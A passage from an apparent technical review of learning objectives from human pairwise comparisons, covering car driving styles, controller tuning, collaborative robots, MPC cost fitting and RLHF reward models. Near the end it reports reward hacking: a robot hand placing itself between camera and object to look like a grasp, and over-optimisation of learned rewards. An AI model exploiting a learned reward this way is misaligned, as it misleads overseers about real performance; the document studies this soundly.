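The algorithm uses the proxy as its prior belief, so the passenger's answers have to outweigh the proxy wherever it is wrong. In the example, the proxy scores the short gap 1 higher than the long gap. Suppose the passenger always picks the long gap, her noise level σ is 0.5, and the algorithm has the exact proxy scores. The number of answers she needs depends on how large a correction the prior allows for. Let τ be the prior standard deviation of the correction to the difference between the two gaps' scores. The most probable latent objective then favours the long gap after 0.89/τ² answers, rounded up. That is one answer if τ is 1, four if it is 0.5 and fifteen if it is 0.25.

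The 2026 method estimates the size of the correction from the data, so a run of surprising answers reduces the weight it gives the proxy. But with only a few answers, the estimate still depends heavily on the engineer's starting assumptions. Neither version can easily learn that a proxy runs opposite to the passenger's preferences, because the first fixes ρ at 1 and the second doesn't allow negative values.

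Suppose the 2025 method is used with the rater from the earlier probit example, who picks the better of two runs 76% of the time. If β is 10, one of her answers carries about as much weight as ten virtual answers to the same question. If all 243 virtual answers concerned that question and were wrong, she would need about 24 answers to cancel them. The formula also treats the 243 answers as independent, although they all come from the same few drivers, so if those drivers share a habit, the model counts it 243 times.

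A harder problem is that some styles may never be shown to the passenger. Both studies choose pairs by the EUBO rule, which favours high expected utility, so long gaps will rarely come up if the proxy gives them a low enough score. Theiner and colleagues show that their method concentrates on styles that are reasonable according to the proxy. They rightly see this as kinder to the passenger, but it could also prevent her from seeing the style she would have liked best.

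### Drivers are a biased guide to passengers

One reason to expect such a bias is that the proxy assumes people want to be driven the way people drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a simulator. The students first drove themselves and later rode with four automated styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and, without knowing it, their own. Overall, they preferred a style more defensive than their own. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they believed was most like theirs, but about half were wrong about which one that was.

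The effect depended on the situation and was significant in only two of the four tasks. One was changing lanes around a slow car, where the defensive style kept a much longer distance than most students had kept in their own driving. A proxy built from the students' driving would have led to roughly the same mistake as in the example.

The simulator in that study didn't move, but Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a moving one in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*. Their participants also favoured a more passive style, and the results didn't support the idea that people prefer their own. Ten of the 42 participants stopped early because of motion sickness, and the analysis excluded them. They might well have wanted the gentlest ride, so the study may understate the preference for passive driving.

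The Darmstadt evaluations can't reveal this bias, because their simulated passengers were models of drivers on the same track. A better test would count the comparisons needed to find the preferred style of a simulated passenger who wants to corner more slowly than anyone in the recordings, though testing with real passengers would be better still.

Experiments with numerical scores show that a bad proxy can do lasting harm. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which the proxy was unrelated to the real objective. Multi-fidelity search never got as close to the best settings as a search that ignored the proxy. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it wasted its budget on useless proxy queries. The Darmstadt methods avoid that waste because they finish their simulations before using any of the passenger's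 time, but a bad simulation would still give them a misleading prior.

Mikkola and colleagues propose running an ordinary search alongside the combined model. Their algorithm tries the settings from the ordinary search unless the combined model is already fairly certain about them and its own suggestion is expected to give enough information for the effort required. With high probability, this limits how much worse the result can be than without the source that takes less effort to query. The guarantee covers numerical scores, so extending it to comparisons would take further work.

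The closest test with real people used corrections instead of comparisons. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested a Porsche speed assistant with 43 people in a moving simulator. When a driver pressed a pedal, the assistant changed its speed for that stretch to roughly the average of its speed and the driver's. If it drove at 80 km/h and the driver wanted 100, it would drive at about 90 on the next lap and, if corrected again, about 95 on the lap after that.

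Forty of the 43 participants rated the adapted speeds higher, and the share of driving time with a correction fell from 55% to 23%. Participants always tried the adaptive version second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The assistant also learned from accidental corrections, which the affected drivers found difficult and irritating to undo. Undoing them is slow because, with averaging, each new correction removes only about half of the error.

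### Limits outside the passenger's choice

In the Darmstadt planner, the passenger's answers change only the five comfort weights. The edges of the road, the top speed and the physical limits of the car remain constraints, and so does a limit on tyre grip:

(forward acceleration / its maximum)² + (sideways acceleration / its maximum)² ≤ 1

A car that brakes at 60% of its maximum can corner at no more than 80% of its maximum at the same time, because the squares of the two fractions can't add up to more than 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). A passenger's answers can't change this limit, however much she likes speed.

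Limits are less secure when they are only terms in the objective. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* describes a simulated car in traffic that learns a passenger's weights for speed, smooth acceleration and avoiding motion sickness. These three weights add up to one and the weight on collision risk is fixed, but the passenger's preferences still affect how much risk the car takes. For a simulated passenger who cared only about speed, the weight on speed rose from 0.33 to between 0.87 and 0.98, so speed counted nearly three times as much against collision risk as before. The shortest time to collision then averaged between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the scenario, compared with 3.8 to 4.5 seconds for a passenger who also cared about comfort.

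A separate safety supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and overrides it if necessary. The car had no collisions in almost 3,500 simulated drives. But when the supervisor or the backup planner took over, the car sometimes exceeded its motion limits. Sideways acceleration reached 11.7 metres per second squared, against a limit of 2.2. The engineers would therefore have to build the limits into these backups too before trying the system in a real car.

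A car that adapts to its passengers may also learn to break traffic law unless engineers prevent it. The standard Porsche assistant never exceeds the speed limit, but the adaptive version could learn to do so from a driver's corrections. A passenger may also like a car that rolls slowly through a stop sign. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, trained two ordinary preference models on one person's choices between lawful drives. The models ranked a lawful drive above one that broke the stop rule only 40% and 31% of the time. Adding 50 training pairs, each with an unlawful drive marked as the less preferred, raised these figures to 87% and 100%.

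The researchers' method always picked the lawful drive, because it learns only the weights inside a written rule, as in the earlier example of clearance and punctuality. It also predicted people's choices between lawful drives about as well as the ordinary models did. The eight participants each judged 50 pairs per scenario, which Karagulle and colleagues say could be overwhelming.

### People outside the car

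A passenger who chooses a one-second gap also chooses it for the driver in front, who has no say in the decision. Cyclists whom the car overtakes and pedestrians judging whether it will stop have no say either. Traffic rules give these people some protection, but a car can obey every rule and still frighten them.

Researchers can also ask other drivers how an automated car affects them. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports what 13 people said about driving near one. Seven said they had reacted more cautiously, for example by keeping a larger distance or waiting for the automated car to act. One said the car "didn't know what he wanted to do". If other drivers give way to a hesitant or pushy car, its passenger may enjoy a ride that inconveniences them, and she will then favour the settings that produced it when she compares rides.

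People outside the car can affect how comfortable passengers are with its driving style. In a simulator experiment in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), a crossing pedestrian made no significant difference to passengers' comfort when the car drove calmly. When it drove more dynamically, braking for the pedestrian caused the most discomfort. So a passenger who tunes the car on an empty track may choose a style that she would reject in town. Her discomfort also reflects only the dangers she notices, and she may not see a cyclist behind the car. As the study's title suggests, reading her face with a camera isn't a reliable substitute for asking her. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* nevertheless assumes that a car can measure its passenger's emotions and derive comparisons from them.

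Pooling other road users' answers with the passenger's would hide their disagreement, just as pooling exoskeleton wearers' answers would hide theirs. It seems better to use other road users' answers to set limits on the passenger's choice. If drivers in front feel threatened by gaps of less than 1.5 seconds, engineers can make 1.5 seconds the minimum and let the passenger choose any longer gap.

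## Process plants, buildings, engines and factory robots

Engineers in process plants often choose between controllers by looking at plots of how a temperature or pressure responded, so comparing pairs of runs fits the way they already work. But almost all published tests of the method use simulations or laboratory machines, and the raters are usually researchers or students rather than plant staff.

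### A control loop tuned with forty comparisons

Coutinho, Castillo and Reis (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, tuned a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term, on a simulated process. When the process's input changes, its output closes about 1% of the remaining gap to its new level every second, so it gets 63% of the way in about 100 seconds. They tuned the controller's gain and its integral time, which determines how slowly the integral term acts.

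The rater was Lino Santos, a professor who had co-written an earlier paper on Bayesian controller tuning with Coutinho and Reis. He wanted "a fast and stable response, with minimal overshoot and moderate controller action".

The algorithm chose its pairs by the EUBO rule (expected utility of the best option), which gives each pair this score:

EUBO(A, B) = expected value of max( f(A), f(B) ) = μ_B + Δ Φ(Δ/s) + s φ(Δ/s)

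Here μ_B is the surrogate's prediction for B, Δ is A's predicted lead over B, and s is the uncertainty about that lead. Φ is the same function as in the probit model, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose run A has a predicted utility of 1.0 and there are three possible partners for it:

| Pair | Partner's predicted utility | Uncertainty s | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
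| A and C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.23 |
| A and D | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

B can't beat A by much, and D is almost certainly worse than A. C is probably worse than A too, but it might be much better, so the rule picks A and C to show the rater. D is as uncertain as C, so uncertainty alone isn't enough for a run to be picked.

Each of the five sessions began with ten runs and 30 randomly chosen comparisons among them. EUBO then picked ten pairs of new runs to compare, which brought the totals to 40 comparisons and 30 runs. Nine comparisons are enough to link ten runs, so the other 21 could have shown how often Santos contradicted himself, which GLISp's comparisons can never show. The study doesn't report how often he did.

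### When a Pareto front is the better tool

Santos's wishes conflict, because a faster response usually needs more controller action. Instead of asking for comparisons, an engineer can measure each goal separately and look for the Pareto front. This is the set of results that can't improve on one goal without getting worse on another. Take four controllers for the heated room:

| | Minutes to reach 20 °C | Overshoot |
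|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 120 | 0 °C |
| Medium | 60 | 1 °C |
| Uneven | 70 | 2 °C |
| Strong | 25 | 3 °C |

The uneven controller is slower than the medium one and overshoots more, so nobody who cares about these two goals should choose it. The other three form the front, and the occupant can pick the one she likes without first deciding how many minutes a degree of overshoot is worth.

Coutinho and colleagues compared their method with a multi-objective search of this kind. The search measured the total error during a run and the total movement of the controller's output, and chose each new run by how far it was expected to extend the front. At the end, Santos saw three points from the front. A third method used the same number of comparisons as Coutinho's but picked the pairs at random. Santos then chose his favourite from the final results of all three methods.

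Santos preferred the result from EUBO in three of the five sessions. In a second series, with half as many runs, he preferred it in all five. If the three methods were equally good, EUBO would win at least three of five sessions about 21% of the time, but all five less than 1% of the time. Its advantage is therefore clearest when there are few runs. This makes sense because the multi-objective search spread its runs along the whole front, including parts Santos would never have wanted, while EUBO soon concentrated on a small region.

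The test slightly favoured EUBO, however, because Santos answered 40 questions for it but saw only three points from the front. A few more points might have closed the gap. EUBO's final gains also ranged from 5.7 to 14.7 in the long sessions but only from 9.3 to 11.1 in the short ones, which is odd because more data should have narrowed the range. Perhaps Santos found quite different gains about equally good.

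A Pareto front is hard to read when there are more than three goals, as Coutinho and colleagues point out, but software can do some of the interpretation. Petrovic, Susto and Cenedese (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, tuned two gains in a real industrial motor drive against four measures: average error, late error, overshoot and ripple. Fifteen unattended runs took about a minute and a half, and 100 took 12 minutes. The controllers performed about as well as one tuned by experienced technicians. Having a person compare pairs of results would have been by far the slowest step.

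After the search, the software discards any controller that breaks the engineer's limits on overshoot or ripple. It then picks the one closest to the best value on every measure, using weights that the engineer can change from "fast" to "smooth" without new runs. The choice of weights made only a modest difference for this simple controller. The motor carried no load and produced no torque during the tests, so the tests don't show how it would behave when driving a machine.

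A Pareto front works better than comparisons when the measurements capture what people care about and many runs are practical. It also suits a plant whose priorities change, because the alternatives remain available. Comparisons make more sense when only a few runs are practical or when something important has no measurement. An engineer can also combine the two by letting a computer find the front and asking the operator to compare a few points on it.

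### Adjusting a system while it runs

All these searches end with fixed settings. Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, propose a controller that keeps learning from comparisons while the system operates. For a single input, such as a heating level, it works like this:

1. The controller nudges the input up or down at random.
2. At the next time step, the user says whether things are better or worse than at the previous one.
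3. If they are better, the controller moves its baseline input a fixed distance in the direction of the nudge. If they are worse, it moves the same distance the other way.
4. It adds a new random nudge and asks again.

Suppose the input is a target temperature of 20 °C, the nudge is 0.5 °C and the fixed distance is 0.1 °C. If the controller tries 20.5 °C and the occupant prefers it, the baseline becomes 20.1 °C. A single answer is weak evidence, but on average the baseline moves in the right direction. An occupant who wants the room warmer might approve of 60% of upward nudges and 40% of downward ones, in which case the baseline rises by an average of 0.02 °C per question. The controller is estimating which direction reduces discomfort without measuring discomfort itself.

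At that rate, moving the baseline by one degree takes about 50 questions. A larger step would reach the best temperature in fewer questions, but every answer moves the baseline by a full step, even when it is already at the best temperature, so the baseline would also fluctuate more around that temperature.

Wang and colleagues prove that the system stays within bounds and that the input ends up, on average, close to the best one. The proof makes several assumptions:

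- For any constant input, the system settles by itself at a single steady state.
- Discomfort is a smooth, strongly convex function of the input, which means a bowl with one lowest point and no flat stretches.
- The user's answers follow the logistic model.

The bounds are also useful only for systems that settle quickly. According to their formula, the system must close more than 29% of the remaining gap to its steady state between one question and the next. A heavy building that takes ten hours to close 63% of a gap would take about three and a half hours to close 29%. At 50 questions per degree, the occupant would wait about a week for the temperature to change by one degree.

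Asking more often doesn't help, because the occupant would be judging a change that hasn't taken full effect. Suppose she is cold, and the controller nudges the heating up at 9:00 and back down at 9:10. At 9:20 the radiators are still warm and the room is still heating up, so she truthfully answers that she is more comfortable than at 9:10. The controller therefore lowers the heating further, although the earlier increase is what helped. Wang and colleagues warn that users know little about such delays, and that following their preferences directly could make a system unstable.

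All the tests were simulations. In one, a slower system overshot more and varied more around its target. In another, the controller looked for the best temperature in a model building, and a standard formula for the percentage of dissatisfied occupants replaced the user. The formula isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover this test. The controller still found the right temperature, but only "with careful tuning" of the nudge and the step. In a real building, an engineer would have to tune them without knowing the best temperature.

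### When every sample costs material

In manufacturing, the rater may judge a product instead of a trajectory. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues tried the method on laboratory food extrusion, in which a machine pushes a moist mixture through a shaped opening (*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, 2025). People must judge each sample while it is still warm, so they can compare it only with the previous one.

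Erarslan and colleagues argue that the best way to compare samples depends on the cost of producing them and the cost of judging them. If samples are cheap and judging is expensive, the rater should see two new samples each time. If the costs are similar, comparing one new sample with one old one is better value. If samples are very expensive, the rater should compare each new one with all the earlier ones, provided that the earlier ones have not deteriorated.

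Their method also accepts "no difference" as an answer and estimates the rater's just-noticeable difference from the answers. The acquisition rule can then avoid new samples that are probably too similar to the last one to tell apart, as well as those whose result is obvious. In tests with artificial functions, the method clearly outperformed competing methods once 10–20% of the answers were ties.

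The model assumes that production is perfectly repeatable, but in a factory it rarely is. If a new batch of raw material makes a sample tougher, the algorithm will attribute the change to the settings. Repeating the same settings from time to time would show how large such differences are, but each check uses more material.

### Engines and plasma treatment

Time on a test engine is also expensive, so Chin (2022), in *Model predictive controller tuning by machine learning and ordinal optimisation*, tried to do most of the tuning offline. The thesis covers the air path of diesel engines, the part that supplies the cylinders with air. It presents two ways of learning a latent objective from pairwise rankings of engine trajectories. Both respect monotonicity constraints, which an engineer could use to ensure, for example, that more overshoot never improves a run's score, even if a few of the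 rankings were careless.

Some controllers that Chin tuned offline beat a manually tuned one on a real engine test rig, and the manual one was about as good as proprietary production controllers. This is an impressive industrial result, but it supports a different part of the thesis, about how to pick controllers in simulation that are likely to perform acceptably on the real engine. It doesn't show that human comparisons led to better controllers.

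In *Coactive Preference-Guided Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025), Shao, Chakrabarty and colleagues simulated tuning a model predictive controller for plasma treatment, in which a jet of ionised gas heats a small area of tissue. The patient could compare two outcomes and also suggest a better one, much as the Atalante wearers could ask for longer steps. Over 256 repetitions, the search did better with suggestions than without them.

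However, the "patient" was a formula. Its comparisons of similar outcomes included some random errors, but its suggestions always moved 30% of the way towards the ideal treatment, which a real patient doesn't know. The full search also used 155 treatments, far more than anyone would accept just to personalise a controller.

Shao and colleagues describe one term of the formula as a safety limit that keeps the skin below 45 °C. As printed, however, the term adds up the squared distance from 45 °C, so it penalises a treatment that stays at 40 °C as much as one that stays at 50 °C.

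### An industrial arm and a score that did not fit

In *How to Capture Human Preference* (2025), De Witte, Taets and colleagues at Ghent University tried the method on a KUKA industrial arm that pushes a block to a target. Each session involved four settings, 15 comparisons and 30 runs. With the best settings, the arm pushed the block to the target in about 6 seconds. They tried three acquisition rules on the arm, with three sessions for each, and EUBO did best.

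They also tested whether the expert could write the score down as a weighted sum of the time taken, the final distance from the target and the abruptness of the arm's sideways movements. The expert chose weights in simulation but turned out to care much less about speed on the real arm. The team then refitted the weights to match the expert's favourite runs. Relative to time, the weight on distance rose from 10 to 214 and the weight on abruptness from 10 to 314.

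Even the refitted formula often disagreed with the expert's choices. For example, it gave a fairly good score to a slow push that needed a large correction at the end, because no term penalised such corrections. Some of the other disagreements may have come from the expert's own inconsistency, since De Witte and colleagues didn't repeat pairs to measure it. Still, these results are better evidence of a specification gap than the car study by Zhu and colleagues, which didn't report the formulas that failed.

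### Robots that work beside people

In collaborative work, the rater is also part of the system. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives* (Cella, Ristic and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm held a large curved workpiece and turned it to follow the hand of a person spray-painting it with food colouring. GLISp tuned how long the operation took, how quickly the robot reacted and how much it amplified the hand's rotation.

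Fifteen students each spent about an hour on the task. They settled on durations between 14 and 50 seconds, and people of similar height tended to choose similar settings. Only one run was infeasible, because it would have required the robot's joints to move too fast.

With the tuned robot, the up-and-down spread of the hand was 31% lower on average than when painting a stationary piece, though it was higher for two people. The sideways spread fell by 29% to 73%, but this figure is less reliable. Cella and colleagues split the hand positions from the tuned run into two clusters, one for each stage of the task, and used the larger spread, but they didn't split the positions from the stationary run. If a hand had moved evenly over the same width in both runs, this calculation would still have shown a 50% reduction. They also didn't compare the tuned robot with one on sensible default settings,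 so most of the benefit may come from having a robot turn the piece rather than from the tuning.

In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two robot movements they trusted more. The robot poured coarse salt, which stood in for a "hazardous chemical", into a beaker held by the participant. Fourteen students and research staff made 15 comparisons each, while the algorithm adjusted the robot's speed, its distance from the body and the height of its hand.

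The team then trained models to predict these choices from measurements such as reaction time and where people were looking. The best model was right 84% of the time, but only 210 of the examples were real answers. The researchers added 630 artificial ones, labelling each by a majority vote of the five nearest real ones. They describe this step before the split into training and test data, so the test data may have included artificial examples. If it did, the 84% partly measures how well the model reproduced the labelling rule.

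Campagna and colleagues hope that such a model could replace the questions. The model would first have to learn each person's habits, because body language varied between participants. When the robot moved in a way they trusted, one participant focused more on the task and another focused less.

The algorithm searches for the movement that people trust most, but the researchers note that too much trust can lead to collisions.

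In physical collaboration, the person and the robot push on the same object, so the controller's settings determine how heavy or responsive the robot feels. Jetti, Braghin and Roveda (2025), in *Unified Safety-Aware Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Controller with Online Continuous Learning*, tested this kind of personalised tuning on a real Franka arm. They combined it with built-in safety rules, which a user's preference for a lighter-feeling robot shouldn't be able to change. Franceschi and Beschi (2023), in *Human Preferences' Optimization in pHRI Collaborative Tasks*, evaluated measured performance and people's impressions, and gave participants a questionnaire about whether the method was practical.

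Because a pleasant movement can still strain the body, Karimi, Lavit Nicora and colleagues (*A framework for human–robot collaboration enhanced by preference learning and ergonomics*, 2024) considered ergonomics along with preferences in an assembly task, and report a lower physical workload. Veerappan, Mantovani and colleagues (*Experience in Engineering Complex Systems*, 2025) let raters answer "much better" as well as "better" and state how certain they were. This approach gave promising results on a robot that applies sealant and on a collaborative task.

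### How close this is to production

| | System | Where the runs took place | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coutinho and colleagues | Process control loop | Simulation | One control expert |
| Wang and colleagues | Building temperature | Simulation | A comfort formula |
| Shao and colleagues | Plasma treatment | Simulation | A formula with errors |
| Erarslan and colleagues | Food extrusion | Laboratory | Human experts |
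| De Witte and colleagues | Block pushing | Laboratory, industrial arm | One expert |
| Cella and colleagues | Spray painting | Laboratory | 15 students |
| Campagna and colleagues | Pouring chemicals | Laboratory | 14 students and research staff |
| Petrovic and colleagues | Motor drive | Test bench, industrial drive | Four measurements |

None of these runs took place on a production line, but companies are interested. EIT Manufacturing's *Human-Centric Preference-based Optimisation* describes a project in which the software company Santer Reply and its partners are building a tool for operators who can't program. The first uses include 3D printing and industrial CT scans for defects inside parts.

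These are sensible places to start, because an operator can look at two scans and see which is clearer. But the project page lists expected benefits, such as shorter set-up times, and gives no measured results. EIT Manufacturing also expects the tool to need customising for each process, which may offset some of the engineering work that comparisons save.

A simpler way to use human judgement is to ask people for numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Stenger and colleagues cite several hardware experiments in which an ordinary Bayesian optimiser tuned the controller from such ratings.

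### What a trend plot hides

An operator usually sees a run as a trend plot, with the measurement and the controller's output drawn against time. The plot shows overshoot, slow settling and large swings clearly, but it is much worse at showing wear. If a valve jitters by 0.2% of its range every second, the plotted line looks almost smooth, yet in a day the valve travels as far as it would in 173 full strokes. A computer can easily add up this movement, as Coutinho and colleagues did for their multi-objective search.

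Energy use is also hard to judge from a plot. Two controllers can produce similar heating curves even if one uses 3% more steam, and over a year that difference may matter more than the overshoot that decided the operator's choice. Printing the energy used beside each plot would help, though the operator would then have to decide how much it should count.

Rare upsets are harder to handle because the plot may not show them. Thirty ten-minute runs last five hours. If a feed pump fails about once a month, the chance of a failure in that time is about 0.7%. The simulation that Santos judged had no outside disturbances or measurement noise, so he could see how each controller followed its target but not how it responded to them. Engineers can partly fix this by adding the same disturbance to every run, such as a sudden drop in the feed temperature, but only for upsets they have thought of.

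The operator who compares the runs also chooses how the controller behaves for the next shift. One crew may prefer a fast controller because it saves time, while another prefers a smoother one because it sets off fewer alarms. If the tuning produced a Pareto front, the second crew can pick another point on it instead of making their own comparisons.

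## Learning an objective from comparisons and then optimising it

Preference-based tuning normally ends with settings that a person has seen at work. The surrogate helps to find them, and the engineer can then discard it. A more ambitious approach keeps the surrogate as the machine's objective. The machine then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, including in situations that nobody has rated. A few hundred answers can guide a very large number of decisions this way, but an error in the surrogate can affect everything the machine does instead of wasting a single run.

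### A cost function fitted to comparisons

Model predictive control shows the difference clearly because it already minimises an objective at every step. When GLISp tuned the reactor, it chose a weight in that objective, the controller ran with it, and Zhu compared the result with the best run so far. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) collect the comparisons first, then find the weights that best predict which runs win and give the resulting objective to the controller. Nobody has to see that controller run before it starts work.

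The objective they fit is a quadratic cost:

σ = sum over all steps of ( xᵀQx + uᵀRu )

Here x lists the system's positions and speeds, u lists the forces applied to it, and the matrices Q and R contain the weights. With one position and one force, each step would add q × position² + r × force². The test system needs 24 weights.

The fitting is treated as binary classification, with the classes "A was better" and "B was better". The logistic model gives the probability of each class, using the cost σ in place of a utility and a noise level of 1, so the option with the lower cost tends to win. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's answer. If σ is 2 for A and 3 for B, the model gives A a 73% probability of winning. The loss is then 0.31 if the rater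 prefers A and 1.31 if the rater prefers B, so surprising answers change the weights most.

Krupa and colleagues tested this on a simulation of three objects joined by springs, which the controller has to bring to rest by pushing the outer two. They generated 50 closed-loop trajectories with randomly weighted controllers and drew between 20 and 1,000 pairs from them. Despite the study's title, a formula rather than a person answered every comparison.

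In the first test the formula was itself a quadratic cost, so the model could in principle match it exactly. With 1,000 comparisons, the controller's average cost was 1.3% above the ideal, compared with 83% for random weights. The second test used a more lifelike formula that ranked the trajectory that settled sooner higher and broke ties in favour of the smaller peak force, a rule that no quadratic cost can represent exactly.

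| Comparisons used | Test pairs predicted correctly | Median settling time | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 83% | 10 steps | 0.52 |
| 20 | 91% | 16 steps | 0.51 |
| 100 | 94% | 9 steps | 3.21 |
| 400 | 95% | 9 steps | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 8 steps | 2.38 |

Even random weights predicted 83% of the answers, so most of the pairs were easy. With 20 comparisons, the learned cost predicted 91%, but its controller settled more slowly than controllers using random weights. Accuracy on old trajectories is a poor predictor of the controller's performance here because the controller generates new trajectories by minimising the learned cost.

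Krupa and colleagues conclude that a few hundred comparisons are enough for good results. This is fair for the first test, but in the second the median improved by only a step or two. In the first test they also trained 20 versions of each model and kept the one that best predicted 500 further answers, so even the model trained on 20 comparisons depended on those 500 answers.

When Krupa and colleagues removed the tie-break, the controller trained on 1,000 comparisons settled in 5 steps, but its average peak force rose to 6.38, about twelve times that of the random controllers. Without the tie-break, the formula favoured neither small nor large forces, so nothing in it discouraged large ones. An engineer can still impose a hard limit on force, because MPC satisfies its constraints whatever objective it minimises, but the researchers had lifted that limit for this test.

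### Forty answers in place of three hundred

In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them carefully. They begin with 20 random pairs, then add 20 more one at a time, refitting the objective function after each answer.

One version of the algorithm picks from a pool of 280 recorded pairs of trajectories. It favours pairs whose outcome is hard for the model to predict, provided they differ from the pairs already judged and the two trajectories differ from each other. Without the last condition, it would keep selecting pairs of near-identical trajectories, whose outcome always looks uncertain. The other version generates new trajectories by starting the system from an unfamiliar state and running both the latest learned controller and an earlier one. A person then judges which controller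 did better.

Controllers trained on 40 answers performed about as well as one trained on all 300 pairs. Over 200 starting states, the controller from the pool version settled in 8.5 steps on average, compared with 8.9 for the 300-pair controller, and scored better under the preference formula in 101 cases. The controller from the version with new trajectories took 9.6 steps but used less force, and scored better in 98 cases.

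The real saving would be somewhat smaller. After every answer, the researchers fitted the cost twice and kept the controller with the better worst-case settling time. They note that in practice a person would have to make this choice, which adds at least one comparison per round. A formula again supplied the answers, without errors.

### Simulated robots trained on short clips

The same idea had already worked on a much larger scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without showing them the score that defines each task. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robots and programs to collect as much predicted reward as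 possible.

The reward model scores each moment from what the robot observes and does. A clip's total score is its utility in the logistic model. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in the MPC study, and a tie counts as half an answer for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people occasionally make mistakes even on easy pairs. Otherwise, one careless answer about an obvious pair could distort the fit. They averaged several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most.

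With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true score, though each of these results comes from a single training run. In the best-known result, which had no standard score, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips showed 45 minutes of movement, or about 1% of that practice, so the reward model had to judge the rest without human comparisons.

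OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip. It worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons. They had made those comparisons themselves, so the test shows that the robot learned their taste but doesn't show whether other people would share it.

In another experiment, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The reward model may have predicted the raters' answers accurately, but the answers themselves were wrong. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

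Errors in the reward model can make a controller behave strangely. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

### Why optimising harder eventually backfires

Goodhart's law is an economists' adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For reward models, this effect is called over-optimisation. Beyond some point, behaviour that scores higher on the learned objective scores lower on the true one.

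*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system produces a good output 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true value and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the bad output and 0 for the other two, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad output has the highest reward.

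An ordinary accuracy check would hardly reveal this. Among random pairs of unlike outputs, the reward ranks 92% correctly, because the bad output rarely appears. But suppose that the system now produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, a method called best-of-n sampling:

| Outputs to choose from | Chance of keeping the bad one | Average learned reward | Average true value | True value if a perfect judge chose |
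|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

In batches of up to about four outputs, selection mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. Beyond that size, nearly every batch contains a good output, and enlarging it mainly raises the chance that it also contains a bad one. With 19 or more, the result is worse than always taking the first output. The learned reward keeps rising as batches grow, so someone who watched only that number would think the results were steadily improving.

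Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human answers were too expensive, so they had a large "gold" reward model label 100,000 pairs of texts instead. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

They measured how far the optimised system had moved from the original by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

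best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors offset it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2 and return to zero at d = 4. The distance grows very slowly with the number of samples, since d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. Reaching d = 2 takes about 150 samples, and d = 4 takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

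Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original system had only the same effect as stopping the optimisation earlier. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

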